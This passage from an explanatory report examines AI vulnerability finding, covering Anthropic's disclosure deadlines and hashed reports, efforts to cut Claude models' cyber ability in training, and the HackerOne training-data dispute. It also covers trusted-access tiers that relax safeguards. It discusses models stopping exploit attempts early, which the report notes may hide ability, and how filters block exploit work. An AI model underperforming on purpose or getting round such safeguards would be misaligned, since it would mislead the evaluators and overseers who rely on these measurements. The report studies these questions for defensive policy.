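| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of what Anthropic reported to them. The true share is probably higher, because Anthropic counts only the patches it knows about, and some reports may be wrong or too recent for a fix. But the backlog is growing. On 22 May the same dashboard listed 1,596 reports and 97 patches. Over the next 164 days, the totals rose by about 21 reports and about three patches a day.

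Anthropic says that some high- and critical-severity reports have passed the old 90-day deadline without becoming public, but it doesn't say how many. It is giving the maintainers who received them another 30 days before it publishes. All 1,596 reports in the May figures were more than 90 days old by November, and there were only 629 patches in total, so at least 967 old reports, of any severity, had no known patch. This rough minimum could be somewhat too high because Anthropic has since removed duplicates from its totals. The count also includes any reports that Anthropic had already published.

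A deadline pressures maintainers only if they expect the finder to enforce it. Project Zero has almost always enforced its deadlines, whereas Anthropic let serious reports go past its deadline. If Anthropic enforces the new one, the enforcement may change maintainers' behaviour more than the shorter period does.

Anthropic's new deadlines exclude findings that no human has reviewed, such as the output of OSS Scanner, its free scanning service for open-source projects. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, notes that the company did not say which deadline applies to these findings. The exclusion could be large, since 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went to maintainers without an outside firm's check, though Anthropic's own staff may have reviewed some of them.

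The deadline also starts only when Anthropic sends a report. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 of these had gone to maintainers. Some of the other 4,147 are duplicates or bugs maintainers already knew about, but Anthropic says many real ones are waiting because of limited capacity. Attackers can rediscover an unreported bug as easily as a reported one, and its maintainer hasn't begun to fix it. If rediscovery is as common as Anthropic believes, this queue is a bigger problem than the difference between 30 and 90 days.

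### Can maintainers work faster?

Red Hat, which sells and supports its own version of Linux, objects to letting the speed of AI set the pace of disclosure. Three weeks before Anthropic's announcement, Fox (2026) argued in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that AI's speed can't override a process that depends on people and trust. MuyLinux's *La comunicación responsable en la era del “Vulnpocalypse”* (2026), a Spanish article with nearly the same title, makes the case at greater length. Finding a bug faster doesn't speed up the steps that follow, because experts still have to confirm each finding, judge its real impact, develop a reliable fix and advise the people who run the software.

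Companies like Red Hat also have to adapt a fix to their own versions of the software after the original developers write it. Red Hat complained earlier in the year that the people who found one Linux flaw had told the kernel's developers but not the companies that distribute Linux. A distributor left out of the discussions may learn of a bug only when the fix appears, and then has to adapt it while attackers study it. If the maintainer meets the deadline, Anthropic's new rules give that distributor 30 days instead of 45 before full details come out. Red Hat has a commercial interest in early notice, but a late patch would also hurt its customers.

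Stenberg's account of curl supports the objection about capacity. Assessing a report takes hours to days, and better reports take longer. Most reports don't include a fix, but once the team has confirmed a bug, fixing it is usually quick. Valsorda, who used to lead security for the Go programming language, also thinks the main difficulty is deciding which reports are real (*Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, 2026). Risky Bulletin, a security newsletter, warned that sorting through reports could delay patches.

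A shorter deadline can't fix a team's lack of time to handle reports. If a team can handle four reports a week but receives six, its backlog grows by two a week, and after *t* weeks a new report has to wait *t*/2 weeks for its turn. The wait exceeds 30 days after about nine weeks and 90 days after about 26, so the longer deadline gives the team only about four more months before it starts to miss every deadline. To keep up, the team needs fewer reports, more people or less work per report.

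Anthropic's reply addresses the last two of these and, for its own reports, the first. Anthropic promises guidance with each report and a patch or workaround where possible, and it agrees on a pace with a project before sending many findings. Eligible maintainers can apply for six months of free access to Claude. A patch saves little time if the fix was quick to write, although a triggering input can save hours in confirming a crash. The maintainer still has to decide whether the crash matters. A slower pace relieves the maintainer, but it leaves more unfixed vulnerabilities waiting for Anthropic to report them, and it does nothing about reports from other people.

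According to Silvanovich, vendors raised two further problems with Project Zero shortening its deadline too fast. A team might fix the bugs with the nearest deadline before more dangerous ones, or it might decide the deadline is impossible and stop trying to meet it. Project Zero responded by phasing in its 30-day rule over almost 14 months. Anthropic gave maintainers about six weeks' notice of its own 30-day rule.

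Some maintainers have gone further than Anthropic. CPANSec, the security group for Perl's library archive, decided in April to publish after 14 days by default, with extensions on request. It says many people in security regard anything AI can find as "effectively public already". Rudra (2026) reports in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* that the Linux kernel project now sends AI-found bugs through its public process because different people keep finding the same ones. In *Dear Open Source Developers*, Bressers (2026) praises curl for moving low- and medium-severity reports to its public tracker, and hopes this will relieve projects that are "drowning" in reports.

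These projects chose openness themselves, and they can treat a public report like any other bug. A maintainer who receives Anthropic's 30-day notice has the same work to do in less time. The projects' choices suggest that secrecy has become less valuable, especially for minor bugs, but not that every project can fix a serious bug in a month.

### Fingerprints of secret reports

Outsiders can't read the reports that Anthropic is keeping secret, but they can later check that it hasn't rewritten them. For each vulnerability that it has reported or plans to report, the company publishes a hash, a string of 128 characters that a formula called SHA-3-512 produces from a document of any length. The same document always gives the same string, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. There is no known practical way to recover the document from the string or to write a second document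 that gives the same string.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains the procedure. For a bug in Picta, Anthropic would write a document naming the project, the version and the place in the code, with a description, severity ratings and steps to reproduce the crash. At first it would publish only the document's hash and a date. After telling the maintainer, it would add the severity ratings and the date of discovery. Once the disclosure deadline had passed, it would name Picta and publish the document, and anyone could compute the document's hash and compare it with the one published earlier.

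An attacker could recover a short, predictable document from its hash by hashing likely guesses until one matched, but the long technical description makes that impractical. The document contains a hash of the triggering input instead of the input itself, so Anthropic can later prove which file it had without publishing it. Leaving out the input gives users little extra protection while the bug is unpatched, because the document includes the reproduction steps and strong models can often build a triggering input from a much shorter description.

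The hash proves that Anthropic had written a particular document by the time the hash appeared. It doesn't prove that the bug is real or that the date printed beside the hash is correct. That date comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company computed the hash. Someone who wants independent evidence of the date needs a saved copy of the page. The list also doesn't show what Anthropic left out. On 2 November it had 7,349 entries, compared with 37,966 possible vulnerabilities. Anthropic promises never to remove a hash and marks withdrawn entries, which makes mistakes harder to hide.

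Project Zero gives defenders more information before the deadline than Anthropic does. Its *Reporting Transparency* (2025) lists the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline. One entry shows that the team reported a bug in Apple's macOS frameworks on 30 October 2026. Companies that depend on a product can use this to prepare for an update, but they can learn nothing from Anthropic's hashes until the deadline has passed. However, "macOS frameworks" covers an enormous amount of code, while many open-source libraries are small enough for an attacker's model to search completely. Naming one of those libraries could be a useful hint, so Anthropic has good reason to be more secretive about them.

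## Training: Claude Opus 4.7 and HackerOne's confidential reports

A developer might keep vulnerability data out of a model's training because this may leave the model less able to find and exploit bugs, or because the model can't repeat a confidential report it has never seen. Little is public about how developers pursue either goal. The best-known attempt to limit a model's cyber ability during training is Anthropic's work on Claude Opus 4.7. Confidentiality became an issue in early 2026, when security researchers asked HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounty programmes, what it was doing with their reports.

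### What Anthropic changed in Opus 4.7

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 in April 2026, a week after announcing that only a limited group would get access to the stronger Mythos Preview. Anthropic said that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the new model's cyber capabilities, which means lowering them while leaving its other abilities intact. It did not explain how it tried to do this or how well it worked.

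A developer could do this by removing text about vulnerabilities from the training data, by leaving security exercises out of the later stages of training, or by training the model to decline such work or abandon it early. A model trained to decline or abandon the work would still have the knowledge.

In the system card for Opus 4.7, which covers the model's tests and risks, Anthropic mentions data filtering only in general terms, naming deduplication and classification. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 and *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 use the same wording, so it is probably a standard description. Anthropic has not said that it removed vulnerability data from Opus 4.7's training.

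The test results don't show whether the effort worked. The commentator thezvi reports in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that Opus 4.7 reproduced 73% of the bugs in CyberGym, compared with 74% for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 was clearly better at software engineering, so the similar scores could mean that Anthropic prevented an improvement in reproducing bugs.

Another test suggests the opposite. Anthropic gives a model crashes from an old version of Firefox and asks it to build exploits against the browser's JavaScript engine, in a setup that lacks some of the browser's usual defences. According to thezvi, Opus 4.6 partly succeeded in 22.8% of trials and Opus 4.7 in 45.2%. Anthropic later reported a lower figure for Opus 4.7, with at least partial success in 35.2% of trials, which is still well above Opus 4.6's result. Both models built full exploits in only about 1% of trials.

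### Fifteen exploits against seven

The clearest drop is in ExploitGym, where Wang and colleagues gave each model one attempt at turning each triggering input into an attack.

| | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits that used the supplied bug | 15 | 7 |
| Secrets obtained through any bug | 36 | 9 |
| Average time per attempt | 67 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Average cost per attempt | $21.76 | $3.40 |
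| Average cost of a successful attempt | $8.08 | $8.64 |

Wang and colleagues read the records and found that Opus 4.7 often stopped early because it had judged the bug unexploitable. Its successes cost about as much as Opus 4.6's, so the two models seem to have worked similarly on the bugs they pursued. Opus 4.6's successful attempts took 18 minutes on average, longer than Opus 4.7 spent on a typical bug. Stopping early also gave Opus 4.7 less chance to find other bugs. It succeeded through a different bug only twice, compared with 21 times for Opus 4.6.

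Part of the gap between 15 and 7 could be luck. If the two models were equally able and solved entirely different bugs, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 13% of the time, and less often if their successes overlapped. The gap between 36 and 9 is too large to explain by luck, since chance would produce it less than once in 10,000 times. Something about the model or the test had changed, but not necessarily the training data.

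Anthropic may have trained Opus 4.7 to be more cautious about exploits. The study ran under programmes that switch off the filters around a model, but Wang and colleagues point out that this does not remove refusals learned in training. A model that has learned to give up scores the same as one that is unable to continue. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also often stopped early, so stopping early is not unique to Anthropic's experiment.

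The tests of the two models also differed. Anthropic helped run the trials of Opus 4.6, and Opus 4.6 was the only judge of its attacks. For Opus 4.7, a second model also judged each attack, and people settled disagreements. Wang and colleagues used the same prompt for both models, but Anthropic had warned that Opus 4.7 takes instructions more literally and that prompts written for earlier models could give unexpected results.

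ExploitBench partly tests whether Opus 4.7 merely lacked persistence. It awards up to 16 points for progress towards an exploit, and one version prompts the model to continue when it tries to stop. Opus 4.7 scored 3.46 without these prompts and 3.66 with them, so they revealed little hidden ability, at least on this benchmark. Anthropic gives no ExploitBench score for Opus 4.6 in the same comparison, so it is unclear whether Opus 4.7 had lost any ability.

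To isolate the effect of the vulnerability data, a developer would have to train two models that differed only in that data, then give both several attempts at each bug. No developer has published such an experiment on a model of this size.

### Better at cyber tasks without training on them

Anthropic has given a reason to doubt that removing vulnerability data would achieve much. In April 2026 it said that it had not specifically trained Mythos Preview for cyber skills, which had come from general improvements in coding and reasoning. If so, a model could become dangerous without being trained on a corpus like ARVO.

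Two later models provide some evidence for this. In July, Anthropic said in *Introducing Claude Opus 5* that it had "intentionally avoided" training Opus 5 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on cyber tasks. The table compares them with the two Mythos models on two tests. One is the Firefox exercise. In the other, which Anthropic calls OSS-Fuzz after the Google service, the model looks without hints for a bug in a fully patched open-source program, then tries to exploit it.

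| Model | Training on cyber tasks, according to Anthropic | Firefox: full exploits | OSS-Fuzz: any bug found | OSS-Fuzz: highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Avoided | 8.8% | 38.5% | 0 programs |
| Opus 5 (July 2026) | Avoided | 52.4% | 79.4% | 4 programs |
| Mythos Preview | Not specifically trained | 70.8% | 76.7% | 12 programs |
| Mythos 5 | Not stated | 88.4% | 80% | 13 programs |

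The share of programs in which Anthropic's newest Opus model could find a bug doubled between May and July, although Anthropic had avoided training on cyber tasks. By then, Opus 5 was as good as Mythos 5 at finding bugs. Anthropic similarly attributes any cyber skill the smaller Sonnet 5 has to its general ability.

This is good evidence that a developer can leave out security exercises and still get a model that finds vulnerabilities. It is much weaker evidence that vulnerability data doesn't matter, because a model trained without cyber tasks can still be trained on text about vulnerabilities. Opus 5's training data includes public web pages and runs to May 2026, so it would cover years of bug reports, security advisories and fixes unless Anthropic removed them. The data also includes text written by other models, which may have passed on some of those models' skill. Ordinary debugging,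 which Anthropic had strong reasons to train, is also close to vulnerability research. For example, working out why Picta, the invented picture library, crashes on a damaged file is the first half of a security researcher's job.

Opus 5 was well behind Mythos 5 at exploitation. This may be because building exploits takes specialised training that Opus 5 didn't get, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it trained Mythos 5 on cyber tasks, and the two models probably differ in size and other respects. The gap also varies by test. On ExploitBench, Opus 5 produced 99 complete exploits in 410 attempts and Mythos 5 produced 132. The UK AI Security Institute found the two about equally good at attacking small simulated company networks, where Opus 5 completed one attack from start to finish in eight of ten attempts.

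### What happens when developers do remove a subject

The closest controlled evidence comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, published in 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned). They trained some models on the full text and others on text from which they had removed biology documents that could help someone make a weapon. To find these documents, they flagged suspicious ones with a list of keywords, then used a small classifier to select which of those to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

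The filtered models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology but no worse on unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then retrained them on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the kind of text that had been filtered out, and the models resisted better than those protected by other methods. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of this retraining, whereas earlier protections, added after a model has learned the material, often fail after a few dozen. This resistance matters most for models that anyone can download, since their developers can't supervise later use.

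Filtering removed dangerous information from the models' memory, but they could still read and apply it when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool.

In August 2025, Anthropic researchers reported trying something similar. They filtered out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which reduced a model's accuracy above random guessing on harmful questions by about a third. Anthropic therefore knew how to filter out a subject by the time it trained Opus 4.7, but it hasn't said that it did so for vulnerabilities.

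The results probably apply only partly to code. Filtering failed in biology when the model had the relevant documents to hand, and this is the usual situation in vulnerability research, where a model normally has the program's source code and can run the program to test its guesses. A filtered model with internet access could also look up past bugs in the same program.

Dangerous knowledge is also easier to separate from useful knowledge in biology than in programming. Most people never need to know how to make a pathogen more harmful, but anyone who writes C has to know what happens when a program doesn't check a length. A model that can add the missing check to Picta can probably also recognise that it's missing. Filtering out everything about such errors would make the model worse at writing safe code, which would harm defenders.

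Methods of getting past modern defences are a better target because they form a smaller, more specialised body of knowledge that ordinary programmers rarely need. Removing write-ups of finished exploits might therefore weaken a model's ability to exploit bugs more than its ability to find them. Nobody has published a test of this, and a strong model might rediscover the methods from general knowledge of how computers manage memory. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were far smaller than today's strongest and were tested on factual questions, so the experiment can't show how often that would happen.

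### Training on vulnerabilities

Experiments that add vulnerability data to training show more directly how much it helps. Xiaomi's training of MiMo on OSS-Fuzz bugs, described earlier, is one example. In 2025, Terry Yue Zhuo and colleagues reported on CTF-Dojo, a set of 658 security puzzles that a computer can run and mark. They trained models on 486 records of successful attempts and raised scores on three benchmarks by up to 11.6 percentage points. The result suggests that even a modest amount of checked data can help a mid-sized model considerably, although the puzzles are much smaller than real programs.

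Training on labelled code alone seems to help less. The model sees many functions, each marked vulnerable or safe, and learns to tell them apart. De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues (2026) review several discouraging results in *Look Here, Then Decide*. One study of Linux code found that such training made a model more or less likely to flag code as vulnerable without changing how it decided. Others found that trained detectors often flagged the repaired version of a function as vulnerable, and that simple measurements of code could match large language models. Labels derived from fixes are also often wrong.

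A corpus of triggering inputs such as ARVO avoids several of these problems because a computer can check its labels by rerunning a test. Developers can also use that test to reward a model for an input it produces itself, which they can't do with a list of labelled functions. A triggering input is therefore probably more useful for training than a description of the same bug, even though strong models can often rebuild the input from the description.

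De Wachter and colleagues used an existing model with about four billion parameters, Intern-Decision-4B, to decide which parts of a program to examine first, without training it on vulnerabilities. Given one vulnerable and one harmless function, the model scored the vulnerable one higher 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When the harmless function was the repaired version of the vulnerable one, that fell to 56%. The model apparently recognised the sort of code that tends to contain bugs but could barely tell whether a bug was there.

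The model was still useful as part of a larger system. Conventional programs searched more than 4,000 projects for suspicious code, the model ranked the results, and stronger AI agents and people checked the top of the list. The search ran on three desktop-class computers, and the researchers confirmed 187 memory-safety bugs, 160 of which could be of high or critical severity in the worst case. In a test on 75 public vulnerabilities, the ranking put the right function among a project's first 25 candidates in 21% of cases, 1.4 times as often as a random order would. The ranking helped, but choosing where to look and checking the results contributed more.

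Part of the search used old security fixes to look for places where developers had repaired one mistake but left a similar one elsewhere. Public vulnerability data can therefore help find new bugs even if no model has trained on it. De Wachter and colleagues are reporting the 187 bugs to maintainers before publishing details.

### What withholding a corpus could still achieve

If general ability is enough to find bugs, withholding a corpus from the leading developers would change little, because their models would find most of the same bugs, perhaps a few months later. Withholding it would matter more for developers with weaker models, such as a small security company or a criminal group that retrains a downloaded model. They can use specialised training to make up some of the difference.

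The benefit also depends on what else is public. If the ARVO collection were withdrawn, Google's OSS-Fuzz reports would still be available, and so would the code for rebuilding the old programs. Repeating the four-week rebuild of the whole collection would cost roughly $5,000 at four cents per core-hour, a plausible price for rented computing. A determined attacker would lose a month and some engineering work, but many students and small defensive projects would probably give up.

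Withholding data works better if it has never been public. Companies hold private collections of finished exploits, and a model trained on those might gain the exploitation skill that Opus 5 lacked. A private set of bugs also makes a better test, because no developer can have trained a model on it.

### The dispute over HackerOne's reports

HackerOne connects companies with researchers who look for flaws in their systems and earn a reward for each valid report. A report normally explains how to reproduce the flaw, often with an input that triggers it or a working attack. It may stay confidential for months while the company prepares a fix, and many reports never become public.

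In January 2026, HackerOne launched a service in which AI agents test customers' systems alongside people. It advertised the agents as trained on its own knowledge of exploits, built up over years of testing real companies. Researchers asked on social media whether that knowledge came from their reports. Some worried that they might have helped to build a product that would compete with them for rewards. Customers also had reason to care, because the reports describe weaknesses in their systems.

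According to The Register, HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, replied in February that the company does not train generative AI models on researchers' submissions or customers' confidential data, either itself or through other companies. She added that the outside companies whose models HackerOne uses are not allowed to keep such data or train on it.

Sprague's denial is clear, but it doesn't explain what the advertised knowledge of exploits consists of. It could be public vulnerabilities, tests by HackerOne's own staff, or general lessons that people drew from past reports. The denial also refers to generative models, which write text or code. A company could keep that promise and still train a simpler program on reports, for example to recognise duplicates. Such a program would be much less likely to reveal anything because it returns only a score or a category.

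HackerOne's competitors responded by stating their own positions. Bugcrowd's terms bar third parties from training AI models on data from researchers or customers, which leaves some doubt about what Bugcrowd may do with its own models. Stijn Jans, the founder of Intigriti, assured researchers that they own their work. Ownership gives a researcher grounds to complain if a platform misuses a report, but it doesn't amount to a promise not to train on the report.

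None of these promises covers everyone who handles a report. The company whose software has the flaw also receives a copy, and its engineers may paste it into an AI tool that has quite different terms. Researchers increasingly use AI tools to write their reports, so a model provider may have the details before the platform does.

### How a model could leak a live report

Language models sometimes repeat their training text word for word. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of such passages from GPT-2, including some that had appeared in only one document. Later work found that larger models memorise more, and that models are more likely to repeat text that occurs many times in their training data. A confidential report that appeared only once would therefore be fairly safe, but less so if the platform, the customer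 and several tools had each copied it into the training set.

A model could help an attacker without repeating a confidential report word for word. If it had trained on a report about the width check in Picta, it might immediately point to the flawed function when someone asked it to review Picta's code. The answer would look like skilful analysis, and neither the user nor the developer would have any reason to suspect a leak. In the cohttp case, a rough idea of the flaw was enough for AI agents to find the exploit, so even a rough trace of a report in the model could matter.

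How many of the leaked bugs would still be unpatched depends on how soon the model is released after the reports are filed. Opus 5's training data runs to May 2026, and Anthropic released the model on 24 July. A report filed on the last day of May would have been 54 days old at the release, well within a 90-day disclosure deadline. At least 61% of the reports that Anthropic had sent to maintainers by late May still had no known patch by early November. If a developer had trained a model on those reports in May and released it in November, most of the bugs in them would still have been unpatched.

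This kind of leak is also hard to undo. A platform can delete a file or cut off a member who breaks an agreement, as Microsoft did in 2012. Removing one report from a trained model is much harder, and if anyone can download the model, its developer can't recall the copies. The developer could filter the model's answers, but the filter would need to recognise the secret, so someone would have to keep a list of everything the model must not reveal.

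A platform can get much of the benefit of AI without training a model on its reports. When the platform has a question, such as whether a new submission duplicates an old one, it can give a model the relevant reports and show the answer only to people allowed to read those reports. *Deep Ignorance* shows that a model can use a document it has never trained on, which limits what filtering training data can achieve but helps the platform here. The provider still sees the text, so the platform depends on the provider's promise not to keep it.

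Researchers have few ways to check any of these promises from outside. One method is to plant a canary, a distinctive made-up phrase, in a document and later test whether a model can complete it. A platform could put canaries in dummy reports and let an independent auditor test its models and those of its suppliers. A model completing the phrase would be strong evidence that someone had trained it on the reports, but a failure to complete it would be weaker evidence that no one had, because models don't retain most of the text that appears only once in their training data.

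## Restricting the model instead of the data: trusted access

An AI company can limit misuse by controlling who may use a capable model on vulnerability data. The data itself, in a corpus such as ARVO, can stay open to the public and to the company's models. Anthropic and OpenAI both run trusted-access programmes, which give vetted users a model with fewer cyber safeguards than the public gets.

A model on a company's servers is easier to control than a file that triggers a vulnerability. Nobody can take back the file after sharing it, but vetted users of the model receive only its answers, so the company can monitor how they use it and cut off anyone who misuses it. An exploit the model has already written can still leak.

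### Who gets in

Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. In April 2026 it began Project Glasswing, through which organisations that secure critical software can use the model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports about 50 partners in May. The total rose to about 200 in June, when, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), Anthropic added 150 more organisations, including NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA.

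Glasswing was for selected partners, but anyone with a paid account can apply to Anthropic's other programme. That programme originally had one level of access, which did not include the Mythos models. Since 6 October it has had three tiers, all of which include those models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a guide for applicants, sets out the rules.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
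|---|---|---|---|
| Intended for | Security teams, open-source maintainers, bug bounty hunters, independent researchers | Penetration-testing firms and companies' own testing teams | Teams that test systems such as power grids and interbank payment networks |
| Work it allows | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking reported vulnerabilities | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Authorised high-risk attacks on critical systems |
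| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Individuals must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access needs a recognised accreditation, recent credit for finding a vulnerability, or similar proof. It must also confirm that it runs background checks and controls its staff's devices. The maintainer of Picta, the invented picture library, could presumably use Defense Access to find out why a file crashes the program and whether the crash looks dangerous. To settle the question by having the model build a complete exploit, the maintainer would probably need Red Team Access, which an individual can't get.

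Anthropic normally keeps members' data to look for misuse, and people review the activity that its automatic checks flag. Some organisations are exempt from data retention for internal work. Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data, among other things, at every tier. Members need separate approval to use the model on a client's behalf.

OpenAI's programme is called Trusted Access for Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that in April OpenAI began to rely less on restricting what its models do and more on verifying who uses them. It released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses vetted users less often. Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named the first participating organisations, which ranged from open-source security teams to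 large companies.

OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* still prohibits members from stealing data, creating malware or testing systems without permission. OpenAI also set aside $10 million in credits for teams with a record of finding and fixing vulnerabilities in open-source software and critical infrastructure. It now takes applications from companies and security practitioners under the name Daybreak. In *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI asks applicants for extra identification and details of their work, and acknowledges that these checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

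It is hard to say how many defenders these programs have reached. The figure of about 200 for Glasswing is a count of organisations, some of which employ thousands of people. Anthropic's guide to the Cyber Verification Program limits the number of users in the upper tiers but doesn't give the total number of members. According to the guide, Red Team reviews are taking longer than two weeks because of high demand.

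### What the ordinary filters block

The programmes matter because ordinary users get very little help with attacks. Anthropic says in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that its generally available models "block most cyber work".

ExploitGym provides the clearest independent measurement. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 on the benchmark with OpenAI's default filters on, and the filters stopped every attempt. In 88.2% of the 898 cases, they stopped the model before it had taken any action. In the rest, the model made an average of 4.4 requests and was still surveying its target when the filters stopped it. With the filters off, the same model built 120 exploits.

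A public collection of 898 triggering inputs therefore did not help someone who used GPT-5.5 through an ordinary account and openly asked for an exploit. The researchers used default prompting (the benchmark's standard request), so the result does not show how well the filters would stop someone who was trying to defeat them.

The filters also stopped work that a defender might want done. A maintainer with hundreds of crashes could use exploit attempts to learn which ones to fix first, but the request would look much like an attacker's. The tiers are meant to solve this problem, but one test suggests they do so only for some defenders. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports the results of the test, in which Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 tasks from a benchmark called CyScenarioBench.

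| Access | Tasks blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | 50 | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 | At most 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |
| No safeguards | 0 | 34 |

On these tasks, Red Team Access gives a tester everything the model can do, while Defense Access, the lowest tier, gives almost nothing. Anthropic may have intended this restriction if the tasks are mostly attacks. A better test of Defense Access would measure how often it blocks work it is supposed to allow, which Anthropic warns members still happens.

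### What the participants found and fixed

Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities by late May. Anthropic raised its estimate in October. According to The Hacker News, partners verified at least 129,000 vulnerabilities of all severities between April and July, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these were high or critical.

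Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because only some partners answered its survey. Extrapolating this way is risky because partners who had found a lot were probably more willing to respond than those who had found little, and partners apparently decided for themselves what to count as verified.

The number of fixes is much less clear. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported that the project had led to only 217 fixes in seven months. The figure comes from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which counted the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public list. Since early September, the list had gained almost 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

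The figure of 217 is too low. Anthropic's dashboard showed 629 patches on the same date, and VulnCheck itself had traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic. Comparing the fixes with all findings is also unfair to maintainers, because Anthropic had not yet reported most of the findings. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, adds that outsiders can see only the open-source part of the project. When a partner such as Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own product and quietly fixes it, the list doesn't change. Many of the 129,000 vulnerabilities may therefore have been fixed without outsiders being able to check.

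In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier complains that maintainers had patched almost none of the reported flaws and that Anthropic asks the public to trust it without releasing details. Anthropic has good reason to keep unfixed flaws secret, but it could publish how many each partner has fixed without describing any of them.

VulnCheck also doubts that the findings matter much, because attackers have exploited only two of the 442, or 0.45%. This argument is weak, because Google found that attackers exploited an even smaller share, 0.23%, of all vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026. Anthropic's findings may therefore be more attractive to attackers than average, although two cases are too few to tell. The programme also succeeds when users patch a vulnerability before anyone attacks it.

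VulnCheck's figures for curl are more damaging. Of 34 published reports from Anthropic's free scanning service, curl's developers rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. Outside firms had confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed for Anthropic. The two rates aren't comparable, because the scanning service sends reports that no person has checked and curl is unusually well tested. But maintainers have to sort through those reports, which shifts some of the work of finding bugs onto them.

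When Anthropic (2026) announced the scanning service in October, it said of Glasswing that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". It had already found in May that progress depended on how fast people could verify, report and patch vulnerabilities. Giving the model to more defenders helps with this work only if they use it to fix vulnerabilities as well as to find them.

### Who is left out

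In August, Anil Madhavapeddy, who dealt with the cohttp flaw, complained that small projects had no access to the strongest models. His complaint is less valid now that open-source maintainers can apply for Defense Access on their own, and those with important projects can ask Anthropic to scan their code for free. They still need a paid plan, and on the cheapest one they have to buy extra credits to use a Mythos model. A maintainer who has always worked under a pseudonym must show Anthropic a passport or similar document.

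The rules for Red Team Access favour established firms. A small firm without an accreditation or other recognised proof must have been in business for a year, employ at least two testers with certificates in offensive security, and produce a recent contract, report or client reference. These requirements are a reasonable way to keep criminals out, but they also exclude trustworthy applicants who lack the paperwork. Two talented, self-taught testers in Lagos may find them harder to meet than a mediocre consultancy in London. Without figures on where applicants live and how many succeed, we cannot tell how much researchers in poorer countries lose in practice.

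In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe objects more broadly that attackers can already run long, difficult operations with downloadable models while defenders go without the best closed one. Most defenders did lack access to it when GLM-5.2 came out in June. Individual maintainers had to wait until October for the Mythos models. By then anyone could download GLM-5.3, a near equal of the original Mythos Preview, though the programme was offering maintainers newer Mythos models.

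### Who counts as a defender

Each company decides for itself who gets access, and their rules differ. Microsoft keeps makers of penetration-testing tools out of its early-warning programme, while Anthropic has an access tier for firms that attack systems with permission. Anthropic alone decides whether to narrow or withdraw access, and a rejected applicant's recourse is to reapply after seven days.

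Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access, so a company that tests Brazil's power grid would need approval from an American firm working with American officials. That may be reasonable for a model that could help shut down a power grid, but other governments are unlikely to be happy with it for long.

Justin Beals, who runs the security company Strike Graph, told SiliconANGLE in June that "opacity is not a security strategy". He argued that the approved organisations become valuable targets, because an attacker who breaks into one also gets its access, and he wanted Anthropic to check members' security continuously. The October rules partly meet this demand. Anthropic's systems enforce some of them, such as the limit on how long an access key can last, but members only have to attest that they comply with others, including background checks.

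### GLM-5.3 and the length of the lead

Restricting a model protects people only to the extent that attackers have nothing similar. As with uplift, the baseline matters:

protection = probability of success with the restricted model − probability of success with the best alternative.

The best alternative is now an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run. On 14 August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights, the numbers that make up the model, for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. In the meantime, Z.ai ran its own trusted-access programme. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that only selected security partners could use the model during that time.

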